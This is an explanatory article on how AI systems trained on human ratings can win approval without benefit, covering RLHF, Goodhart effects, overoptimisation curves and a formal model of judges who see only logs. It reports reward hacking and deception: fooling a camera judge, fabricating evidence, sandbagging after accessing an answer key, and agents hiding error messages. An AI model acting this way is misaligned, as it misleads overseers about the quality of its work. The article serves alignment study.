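# Human approval versus human benefit as the goal of an AI system

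## What is the difference between pleasing a judge and helping a person?

Developers train many AI systems by rating what the systems do and adjusting them to earn better ratings. The developers usually want something beyond the rating, such as a correct answer, a working program, or advice that leaves somebody better off. Ratings mostly match these goals because people tend to rate good work highly, but a system can also earn a high rating without achieving the goal. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have spent about a decade studying how this happens and whether it gets worse as the systems become more capable.

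OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017), which announced joint work with DeepMind's safety team, describes an early example. The researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched clips of its movements through a camera and picked the clip that looked closer to a grasp. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. They added that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

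The person comparing the clips is the *judge*, or evaluator. Elsewhere the judge may be a paid annotator, a user, an overseer or another AI. *Approval* is the rating a judge gives with the time and information they have. *Considered approval* is the rating the same judge would give after long thought and with full information, which for the robot hand would include a look from the side. *Benefit* is how much good the output does the person, which in this case depends on whether the ball is in the hand. Considered approval is much closer to benefit than approval is, though a fully informed judge can still weigh the facts badly. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives three common proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on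 a program) for working code.

Approval is often a good proxy for benefit, and sometimes the best one available. Researchers used the same 2017 method to train a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. They then spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which produced an uglier backflip.

### From a rating to a training score

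Developers now train language models with a descendant of that method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and an algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions and adds three steps.

Developers first collect ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a sentence or two about each task and showed them pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. The contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair. For a chatbot, annotators compare two answers to the same question.

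The developers then train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the ratings. It gives each output a score r, and the scores have to explain the choices people made:

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If A is one point ahead, it predicts that the judge will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A is two points ahead, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the model to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model supplies these scores because people could never rate everything the model produces.

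The formula refers only to what people chose, not to the ball. Christiano's team allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a mistake that every judge makes in the same direction, such as misreading depth from one camera angle, does not, and the reward model learns it as if it were a preference.

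Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the answer an annotator prefers may be wrong, since it only has to beat the alternative on the screen, which may also be wrong. Lambert also describes how RLHF, since ChatGPT made it famous, has become one stage of training among several. Another stage is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result automatically, and AI models now supply some of the ratings that people used to give. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI ratings in the newest models. These methods still rely on a judge, and even a set of unit tests misses errors its author did not think to test for.

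Three quantities are now in play, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give them separate names. One of their experiments had models write programs:

| Reward | Meaning | In the programming experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Whether the output is really good | The program passes all the unit tests for the problem, 34 on average |
| Human reward | How a person rates the output | A student's verdict after at most ten minutes |
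| Training reward | The score used in training | The program passes the two simplest tests |

The researchers chose the two-test score because it resembled how their student judges worked in a pilot study. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

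*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model from 2017 that raised its score on an automatic word-overlap measure by writing barely readable summaries. Anyone could see the problem and throw the summaries away. An output that raises the human reward without raising the true reward is more dangerous, because it has convinced the people who would otherwise reject it. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies to both automatic measures and human approval.

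### The signal and the goal

So far, approval has meant a training signal, a number used to adjust a model. Whether the finished model *aims* at approval is a separate question, and discussions often confuse the two.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, made the best-known case for distinguishing being trained with reward from wanting reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever was going on inside the robot just before, such as spotting rubbish, gripping it and finding the bin, but the robot need not come to care about the button. Training does select for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce systems that want reward, because it selects equally for everything that reliably goes along with reward, including tidy floors. Turner also points out that evolution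 selected for the spread of genes without producing creatures whose overriding goal is to spread their genes.

The argument shows that training a system with reward does not automatically make reward its goal, but it doesn't show that this outcome is unlikely. The essay describes how the goal could form. If a system is already thinking about reward when reward arrives, training strengthens those thoughts too. The essay also leaves aside systems that begin as language models. These have read a great deal about graders, tests and rewards before their reinforcement learning starts, so they already have the idea of reward for training to strengthen.

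*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference experimentally. It calls a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can also earn high reward without any notion of a grader, and the two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To distinguish them, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

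The researchers used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task done, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. An earlier snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late snapshot's behavior depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, and that dependence had grown during training. It is unclear how far this holds for models that have also had safety training, but the result shows that approval can turn from a signal into something like a goal.

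The robot hand fooled its judge even though it almost certainly had no concept of one. Conversely, a model that does aim at approval can behave perfectly as long as its judge assesses it accurately.

### Why not measure benefit directly?

Training an AI directly on benefit would be simpler than training it on a judge's approval, and in some domains this nearly works. A sum is right or wrong, and a simulator tracks where the ball is. Christiano and colleagues checked their method against the simulator's own score wherever there was one. The backflip had no such score, so they could only test for benefit by seeking approval again, showing people the videos and asking whether the robot had done what they wanted.

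The same thing happens with more elaborate measures. Wen and colleagues define the true reward as what developers really want, and note that in practice it usually comes from experts, often several, working without a time limit. That costs too much for training at scale. In their reading-comprehension task, the "correct" answers were those that three to five people settled on without a time limit.

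AI judges have the same problem. In the experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI model graded answers during training against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain. To find out whether rising grades meant better answers, the researchers had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regrade the same answers and used the panel's unanimous verdict on each item. The paper explicitly treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth. Its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders in medicine and science, about as well as human graders agree with each other. The comparison can reveal mistakes that only the weaker judge makes, but not mistakes that all four models share or a rubric that omits something the patient needed to know.

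The benefit of everyday advice is even harder to measure. It may take years to learn whether someone benefited from taking a job or stopping a medicine, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. Asking the person how it went only produces another rating. Most measurements of the gap between approval and benefit therefore compare a hurried or weak judge with a slower or stronger one. These comparisons measure a real gap but probably underestimate it.

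### A rating as evidence

Even if every route to benefit depends on somebody's judgement, there can be more to benefit than that judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) shows why this matters by distinguishing three roles that annotators can have. They can *extend* the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide *evidence* about something that is true regardless of what they say. Or they can have *authority*, like members of a small legislature, so that their decision settles how the system should behave.

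If the judge's choice defined a good grasp, the hovering robot hand would have grasped the ball, and there would be nothing to fix. The complaint makes sense only if the choice was evidence about where the ball was. Evidence can become unreliable. A thermometer is informative about a room until somebody holds a match to it, and a high rating is informative about an answer until the system that wrote the answer has manipulated the rater. On the evidence view, a rating won by misleading the judge is worth little, however high it is. On the authority view, it is much harder to say what went wrong, because the judge did give the high rating.

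Treating ratings as evidence also changes how a company should gather them. For matters of fact, Coyne would choose annotators for their expertise and ask them what they think is true. It then makes sense to check whether they agree and to summarize their answers by majority verdict. For matters such as offensiveness, where the community's attitude *is* the fact being measured, annotators should represent the community, and a company should keep the spread of their answers instead of averaging it away. Screening out people who disagree with the designers makes sense only for extension, where annotators extend the designers' own judgment. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they informally screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Yet they also told annotators to check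 that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which, as Coyne observes, leaves an annotator unsure whether to follow company policy, personal opinion or public standards.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people's ratings mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. This is another reason to treat ratings as evidence. A reader may reward answers full of citations because citations usually go with accuracy. A system that treats the rating as the definition of good will supply citations whether or not they are accurate.

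Treating approval as evidence of benefit does not fit every case. Lambert's book includes two short poems about an optimistic goldfish for readers to compare, and there is no hidden fact for them to get wrong. Most of the benefit of a poem, or of a chatbot's tone, is that the reader likes it. One can also define good by people's judgement without trusting every judgement they make. In Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents, set out in *Abstract approval-direction*, an agent picks whatever its operator would rate highest upon reflection. This defines good as considered approval, and a click made in four seconds is at most evidence of that.

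### Three ways to win approval without benefit

An AI system can win a judge's approval without helping the person in three main ways, which often occur together. It can persuade the judge that a bad answer is good. Wen and colleagues describe models that back a wrong answer with invented evidence, or with the few lines of the text that happen to fit. It can also hide things from the judge. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's safety documentation in which a model got unauthorised access to the answer key and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. Finally, it can benefit from errors the judge does not notice, without persuading the judge or hiding anything, as when a program fails on difficult inputs but an evaluator accepts it after trying two or three easy ones.

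## Why does stronger optimisation favour the judge's mistakes?

A little training on approval usually improves a model, but problems tend to appear as training continues. This pattern is behind Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart stated that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

An answer's rating is its quality plus the judge's error, so an answer can rate highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Picking the highest-rated answers therefore favours both quality and overrating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and note that no inexact measure avoids it, because each has some error to select for.

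Error of this kind does only limited harm if it is pure noise. Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected result:

expected gain in quality = gain in rating × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error have equal variance, an answer rated four points above average is on average two points better, and the other two points are error. Stronger selection increases both error and quality. Noise makes high ratings overstate quality but never makes the answers worse, so a fall in quality requires a different kind of error.

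### A worked example

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 38% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong but convincing. The judge approves correct answers 90% of the time, plainly wrong ones 20% of the time, and wrong but convincing ones 99% of the time.

Developers usually train a model to earn approval without straying too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when nothing has changed. For each kind of answer, take its new probability times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability), then add up the results. Training with a *KL penalty* maximises

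average approval − (1/k) × KL divergence

A larger k means a weaker penalty and so stronger optimisation. Setting the derivative to zero for each kind of answer gives an exact solution, in which the new probability of each kind is its old probability times exp(k × approval), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| k | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Average approval | KL divergence |
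|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 64% | 0 |
| 5 | 93% | 2% | 5% | 89% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 92% | 0.6 |
| 50 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 97% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0% | 99.6% | 99% | 3.9 |

Accuracy improves at first because the judge is good at spotting plainly wrong answers. Correct answers lead them by 70 points in approval, so each unit of k roughly doubles the ratio of correct to plainly wrong answers. Convincing wrong answers lead correct ones by only nine points, so their ratio to correct answers starts small and grows by about 9% with each unit of k. Accuracy peaks at about 94% when k is a little over 6. By then almost no plainly wrong answers remain, and further training mainly increases the share of convincing wrong answers, which overtake correct ones at about k = 38.

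Someone who watched only average approval would see steady improvement throughout and miss the collapse in accuracy. If the 2% were unusually clear correct answers instead, every approval figure in the table would stay the same, but accuracy would climb from 62% to 98% at k = 5 and to practically 100% at k = 20. Correct answers earn only 90% approval, so an average above that must come from something else. But the developers could know that 90% was the limit only if they already had another way to tell which answers were correct.

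### Why researchers call it adversarial

Researchers often describe this process as *adversarial*, although nobody in the example is trying to fool anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant use the word for cases in which an agent with different goals breaks the link between the measure and the goal. They illustrate this with a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Unlike the breeders, a training algorithm doesn't know what it is doing, but it can have much the same effect because of a difference between two kinds of error.

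Training reinforces a judge's mistakes when they depend on something in the answer. If a judge occasionally clicks the wrong button, a bad answer that benefits has no better chance next time, because the slip had nothing to do with the answer. But if a judge trusts precise-looking details, every answer with invented dates gets a higher rating, so training makes invented dates more common, and soon the model reliably triggers the judge's error.

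Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared selecting among a model's answers with training the model by reinforcement learning. They used small language models and small reward models, with two larger reward models representing true quality. When they picked the best of up to 256 answers from an untrained model, formatting such as bullet points contributed nothing to undeserved reward. When they used reinforcement learning on a model from the same family as its reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the undeserved reward. Reinforcement learning changed what the model wrote, instead of only choosing among answers it already gave.

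A model that knows it is being judged could go further and work out what the judge is likely to miss. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. The late o3 snapshot broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done, which shows that models can now act on beliefs about their judge.

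### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this effect, which they called *overoptimisation*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the *gold* reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and measured how the gold reward changed.

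The experiments used reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*. In best-of-n, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In the worked example, the answer picked from four is correct 90% of the time, but the answer picked from a hundred is correct only 13% of the time, because a hundred answers usually include a convincing wrong one.

With both methods the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n the gold score followed a simple formula:

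gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β the gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has log d in place of the last d, so the decline is more gradual.

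Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the decline came later. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance. Increasing the optimised model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make overoptimisation worse. A KL penalty only stopped the model earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found a related pattern across four language models and 15 datasets. Inside their reward model,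 answers that exploited the reward were extreme outliers compared with those the language models gave before reinforcement learning.

The gold reward in these experiments came from a model, and the proxies learned from that model's choices. The curves therefore show how far a learned judge can differ from the judge it imitates, but they don't measure the original judge's mistakes. Gao and colleagues listed this omission as their main limitation, citing the robot hand. Measuring those mistakes requires experiments with human raters.

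### What later work found

The problem persists in training methods that adjust a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods as well. The effect also appears when performance is measured against known answers instead of by a model standing in for the truth. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose and then fell as n grew.

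Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. The feedback contains only so much information about which answers are good. Moving further than about log M therefore brings no more true gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors instead. The logarithm makes this limit expensive to raise: doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion, for example. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation for their smallest reward model, though a plain logarithm did almost as well there.

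Wang and colleagues found that, by the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in their measure of true quality. True quality levelled off without collapsing, which they attribute to their KL penalty. It fell a little further in a run with a looser penalty.

They also found that models learned to produce whatever their judge scored too highly. One reward model scored confident specifics above honest uncertainty. Models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, although they had already done so in 83% and 95% before this training. The other reward model gave high scores to displays of diligence. Models trained against it stopped answering ordinary factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. One of them left 98% of these questions unanswered, up from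 21%.

Neither reward model penalised or favoured *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice, and it did not grow. Similarly, if the judge in the worked example approved convincing wrong answers exactly as often as correct ones, the convincing wrong answers would settle at about 3% of all answers, however strong the optimisation. Training amplifies errors that raise the score, while errors that the judge merely misses persist. Wang and colleagues' models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

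*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on legal reasoning. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. Its answers grew longer and included more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Early in training, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while the proxy reward rose.

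### How heavy the tails are

Quality levelled off in one of these experiments and fell sharply in another, and in principle it could keep rising. Which of these happens depends largely on how often the judge makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. The paper proves that the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer, determines which law applies.

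An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty offers little protection in this case. Suppose the chance of an error worth at least x points is 1/x³. Under the starting model, an error worth at least a thousand points then has a chance of one in a billion. Raising this to one in a thousand adds about one point to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. With errors worth a million points, the same gain requires a divergence of only about 0.00003. By using ever rarer and larger errors, a model can gain any amount of reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model, and almost no more useful. With a light tail, where the chance of an error shrinks as exp(−x), gaining one point requires a divergence of about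 1, however large the error.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. A ceiling on the reward also rules them out. When Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, the scores looked light-tailed, and even a search for text constructed to earn extreme scores found little. Other sources of reward could be worse. Profits from trading shares, for example, are known to have heavy tails, and limiting them to a fixed range would leave an agent no reason to take account of huge gains or losses.

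Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. Their own reward models looked light-tailed, so they had to explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Their best explanation was that error and quality are not independent.

In the worked example, approval cannot exceed 100%, so the judge's errors have no heavy tail. Accuracy still collapses, because the judge's largest overestimates all fall on wrong answers. In a subtler case from Kwa and colleagues, the judge is right on average at every level of quality but makes larger errors on middling answers than on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers that the judge happens to overrate, and selecting strongly for high scores ends up no better than not selecting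 at all.

### When optimising the proxy stays harmless

Optimisation does no harm when the judge's errors leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a judge who adds the same constant to every score, so that every score is wrong but the best answer still comes first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n and similar methods, as optimisation gets stronger, true quality rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. When it rises and then falls, developers who have some independent measure of quality can find the peak and stop there.

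Under strong optimisation, the judge's ranking of the answers near the top matters most. Suppose the judge in the worked example approved convincing wrong answers 89% of the time, just below the rate for correct ones, instead of 99%. At k = 100, accuracy would be 99% instead of 0.4%. An ordinary test of the judge would barely show the difference, because its share of right verdicts on the model's original answers would rise only from 84.4% to 84.6%. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that, for reward models in general, the result of training depends on their accuracy among high-quality answers, which overall measures of their error can miss. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a possible example. Reward models that reason before giving a score consistently beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once researchers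 trained language models against them.

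## What can a model learn when the judge sees only part of its work?

The judges in the previous section overrated answers they could read in full. A judge who reasons perfectly well can also reward bad work if part of it happened out of sight. ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answers based on web pages they never opened. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands while the person rating it skims a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches a system under these conditions.

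### A judge who has to guess

Let s be everything that happens while an agent does a task, and let o be the part that reaches the judge, such as a log file. Every s has a *true return* G(s), which adds up the points the judge would give each step if they could see it. The true return is therefore a form of considered approval. Since the judge sees only o, they have to guess at the rest. The model describes the guess as a belief B(s | o), the probability the judge gives to s after seeing o, and assumes that the judge values the work at its average return under that belief:

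G_obs = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

If a log could equally well come from work worth 10 points or work worth 2, the judge values it at 6.

The judge chooses between two logs by the formula that reward models use, with G_obs as the score. A reward model trained on enough of these choices recovers G_obs up to a constant, which does not affect which behaviour scores best. Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over everything the agent does. Training therefore maximises how good the work looks to the judge, whereas the developers wanted to maximise J, the average of G.

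This result assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that the developers can collect unlimited comparisons. The reward model already matches its judge perfectly, unlike the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so more data cannot help. The analysis also idealizes the judge, who holds consistent beliefs, averages correctly and makes only random slips when choosing. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad with real judges.

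### Hiding the errors

The main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 for a working CUDA installation, and loses 5 for a failed attempt. The judge sees only the log. The agent can add a few characters to its command that throw away any error messages, so that the log shows successes but not failures. The judge minds a hidden failure slightly more than an open one, so the agent loses 6 points for it instead of 5.

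Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. If the log shows the drivers being installed but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, which is worth −5. A judge who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. If the agent leaves the error visible, the judge correctly values the log at −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the judge's estimate by 2 points but lowers the true value by 1.

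| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return (J) | How it looks to the judge (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors even though the judge already suspects that half of all silent logs hide a failure. If the judge assigns probability h to a hidden failure, a silent log is worth 1 − 6h, while an honest log of a failure is worth −4. Honest logging therefore scores higher only when h exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. If the judge deducted r extra points for hiding a failure instead of one, the threshold would be 5/(5 + r), so a judge who penalizes concealment more heavily can be less suspicious and still make honest logging the better choice. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated judge while varying h and r, and the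 behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

A more suspicious judge can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. If CUDA installs correctly only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers and keep its 1 point, because trying openly averages −2.5. But a judge who is 90% suspicious values the silent log at −4.4, so stopping looks worse than trying. The agent learns to attempt the installation with full logging, mainly because the full log shows that it is hiding nothing. With a more trusting judge, it learns to try and hide the errors. No level of suspicion teaches it to stop, because trying with the errors hidden either produces the same log as stopping or visibly succeeds, so it always looks at least as good to the judge.

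### Cluttering the log

In the other example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The ordinary command logs only failures, so the log looks the same whether the agent installed NumPy successfully or never tried. The agent can also switch on a *verbose* mode, which prints a long record of the installation. This record shows that NumPy is installed, but the judge prefers a log without it, so using verbose mode loses the agent 1 point.

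The table counts points earned after Python is installed. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, a failure loses 1, and the two outcomes are equally likely. When the log is silent, the sceptical judge thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed, and the trusting judge thinks there is a 90% chance.

| What the agent does after installing Python | True average return | To the sceptical judge | To the trusting judge |
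|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy in verbose mode | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With the sceptical judge, the agent learns to clutter the log. With the trusting judge, it learns to skip NumPy and let the judge assume the work is done. Quiet installation is the best of the three options, but the agent learns it with neither judge, because a successful quiet installation looks exactly like skipping, while errors from a failed one are visible in the log.

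Giving a judge more information can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed but make worse use of the time.

### Two errors and a theorem

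Lang and colleagues define two errors that a judge can make about a piece of work:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Two failures are defined by comparing an agent with a reference agent, usually one that behaves in the truly best way, with each error averaged over everything the agent does. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference's and its work looks better to the judge than the reference's does. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference's and its work is truly worse than the reference's. Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. With the sceptical judge, verbose mode is overjustification because it cuts the underestimation error from 2.25 to 0 and loses half a point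 of true return.

Theorem 4.5 of the paper proves that these are the only ways to go wrong in this setting, again assuming that the same events always produce the same log. Suppose one agent behaves in the truly best way but does not get the highest possible J_obs, and another gets the highest J_obs but does not behave in the truly best way. Compared with the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

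The theorem follows from the definitions. For any agent,

J_obs = J + average overestimation error − average underestimation error

The agent with the highest J_obs looks better than the truly best agent but is worse. Its J_obs minus its J must therefore be larger than the best agent's, so its overestimation error is higher, its underestimation error is lower, or both. A higher overestimation error in an agent that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error in an agent that is worse is called overjustification.

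"Deceptive" here describes an effect on the judge's beliefs. It does not require intention, as with the robot hand. Lang and colleagues argue that the theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that works without a separate reward model.

The theorem describes the best possible score but does not show whether training with limited data would reach it. The simulations used a handful of states and an artificial judge, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how often real systems behave this way. The model probably understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that the log depends only on what happens on the computer, not on what the agent chooses to tell the judge. An AI system that managed somebody's savings and also wrote the reports on them would have many more ways to make a bad result look good.

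### When the gap disappears

The judge who was 50% suspicious had the wrong beliefs about the agent that training produced. Once an agent always hides its errors, every silent log conceals a failure. A judge who knew this would value a silent log at −5 and would correctly rate hiding errors at 3.0 points on average, below honest logging at 3.5.

Lang and colleagues show that, in general, if the judge knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the environment, J_obs equals J and the gap disappears. They call this case unrealistic, and it assumes away the problem, since such a judge could work out the agent's average return without looking at any of its work. An annotator rating a model halfway through training knows far less, and their ratings keep changing the behaviour they would need to know about.

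A more practical fix is to keep the same judge but change the assumptions behind the reward model. Ordinary RLHF treats each choice as if the judge had seen everything. If developers knew the judge's beliefs about what happened, they could instead look for the true returns that, averaged under those beliefs, best explain the choices. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of their examples. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three of them, and ordinary RLHF found it in none.

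The failure came in the original CUDA example, where the corrected method still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to discard error messages. If the judge considers both equally likely whenever it sees a success, its choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. Those choices are consistent with 10 points for each kind, but also with 0 points for a success with error logging on and 20 for a success with it off. A reward model that learns the second set of values gives the agent a strong incentive to hide its errors, and no amount of feedback from this judge would correct it.

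Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. Two sets of possible true returns explain a judge's choices equally well exactly when the difference between them, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every log the judge could see. The paper constructs a case in which maximising returns that fit the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than maximising how good the work looks.

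The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the judge cannot tell a quiet success from skipping NumPy. The judge can work out the value of skipping from the points for each step, all of which appear in logs they read without doubt. That leaves only the value of a quiet success unknown, and the judge's rating of a silent log and their known beliefs determine it. The paper proves that in cases like this one, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the returns.

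The judges' beliefs are hard to find out because they differ from person to person, and nobody holds a belief about the entire state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what judges expect about the few features that matter to them. Developers could also pay for complete inspections of some of the work and combine these with cheap ratings of the rest. Or the judge could ask the agent what happened, which would solve the problem if the agent answered truthfully.

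### Asking the model what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the *predictor*, works out what a camera in the vault will show after any given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they would rate highest. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some would score well by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

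More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a way round any set of sensors, and they dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system guarding it. They would rather use what the predictor has already worked out. To predict that a camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. They call this *latent knowledge*, meaning information that a model uses but does not report.

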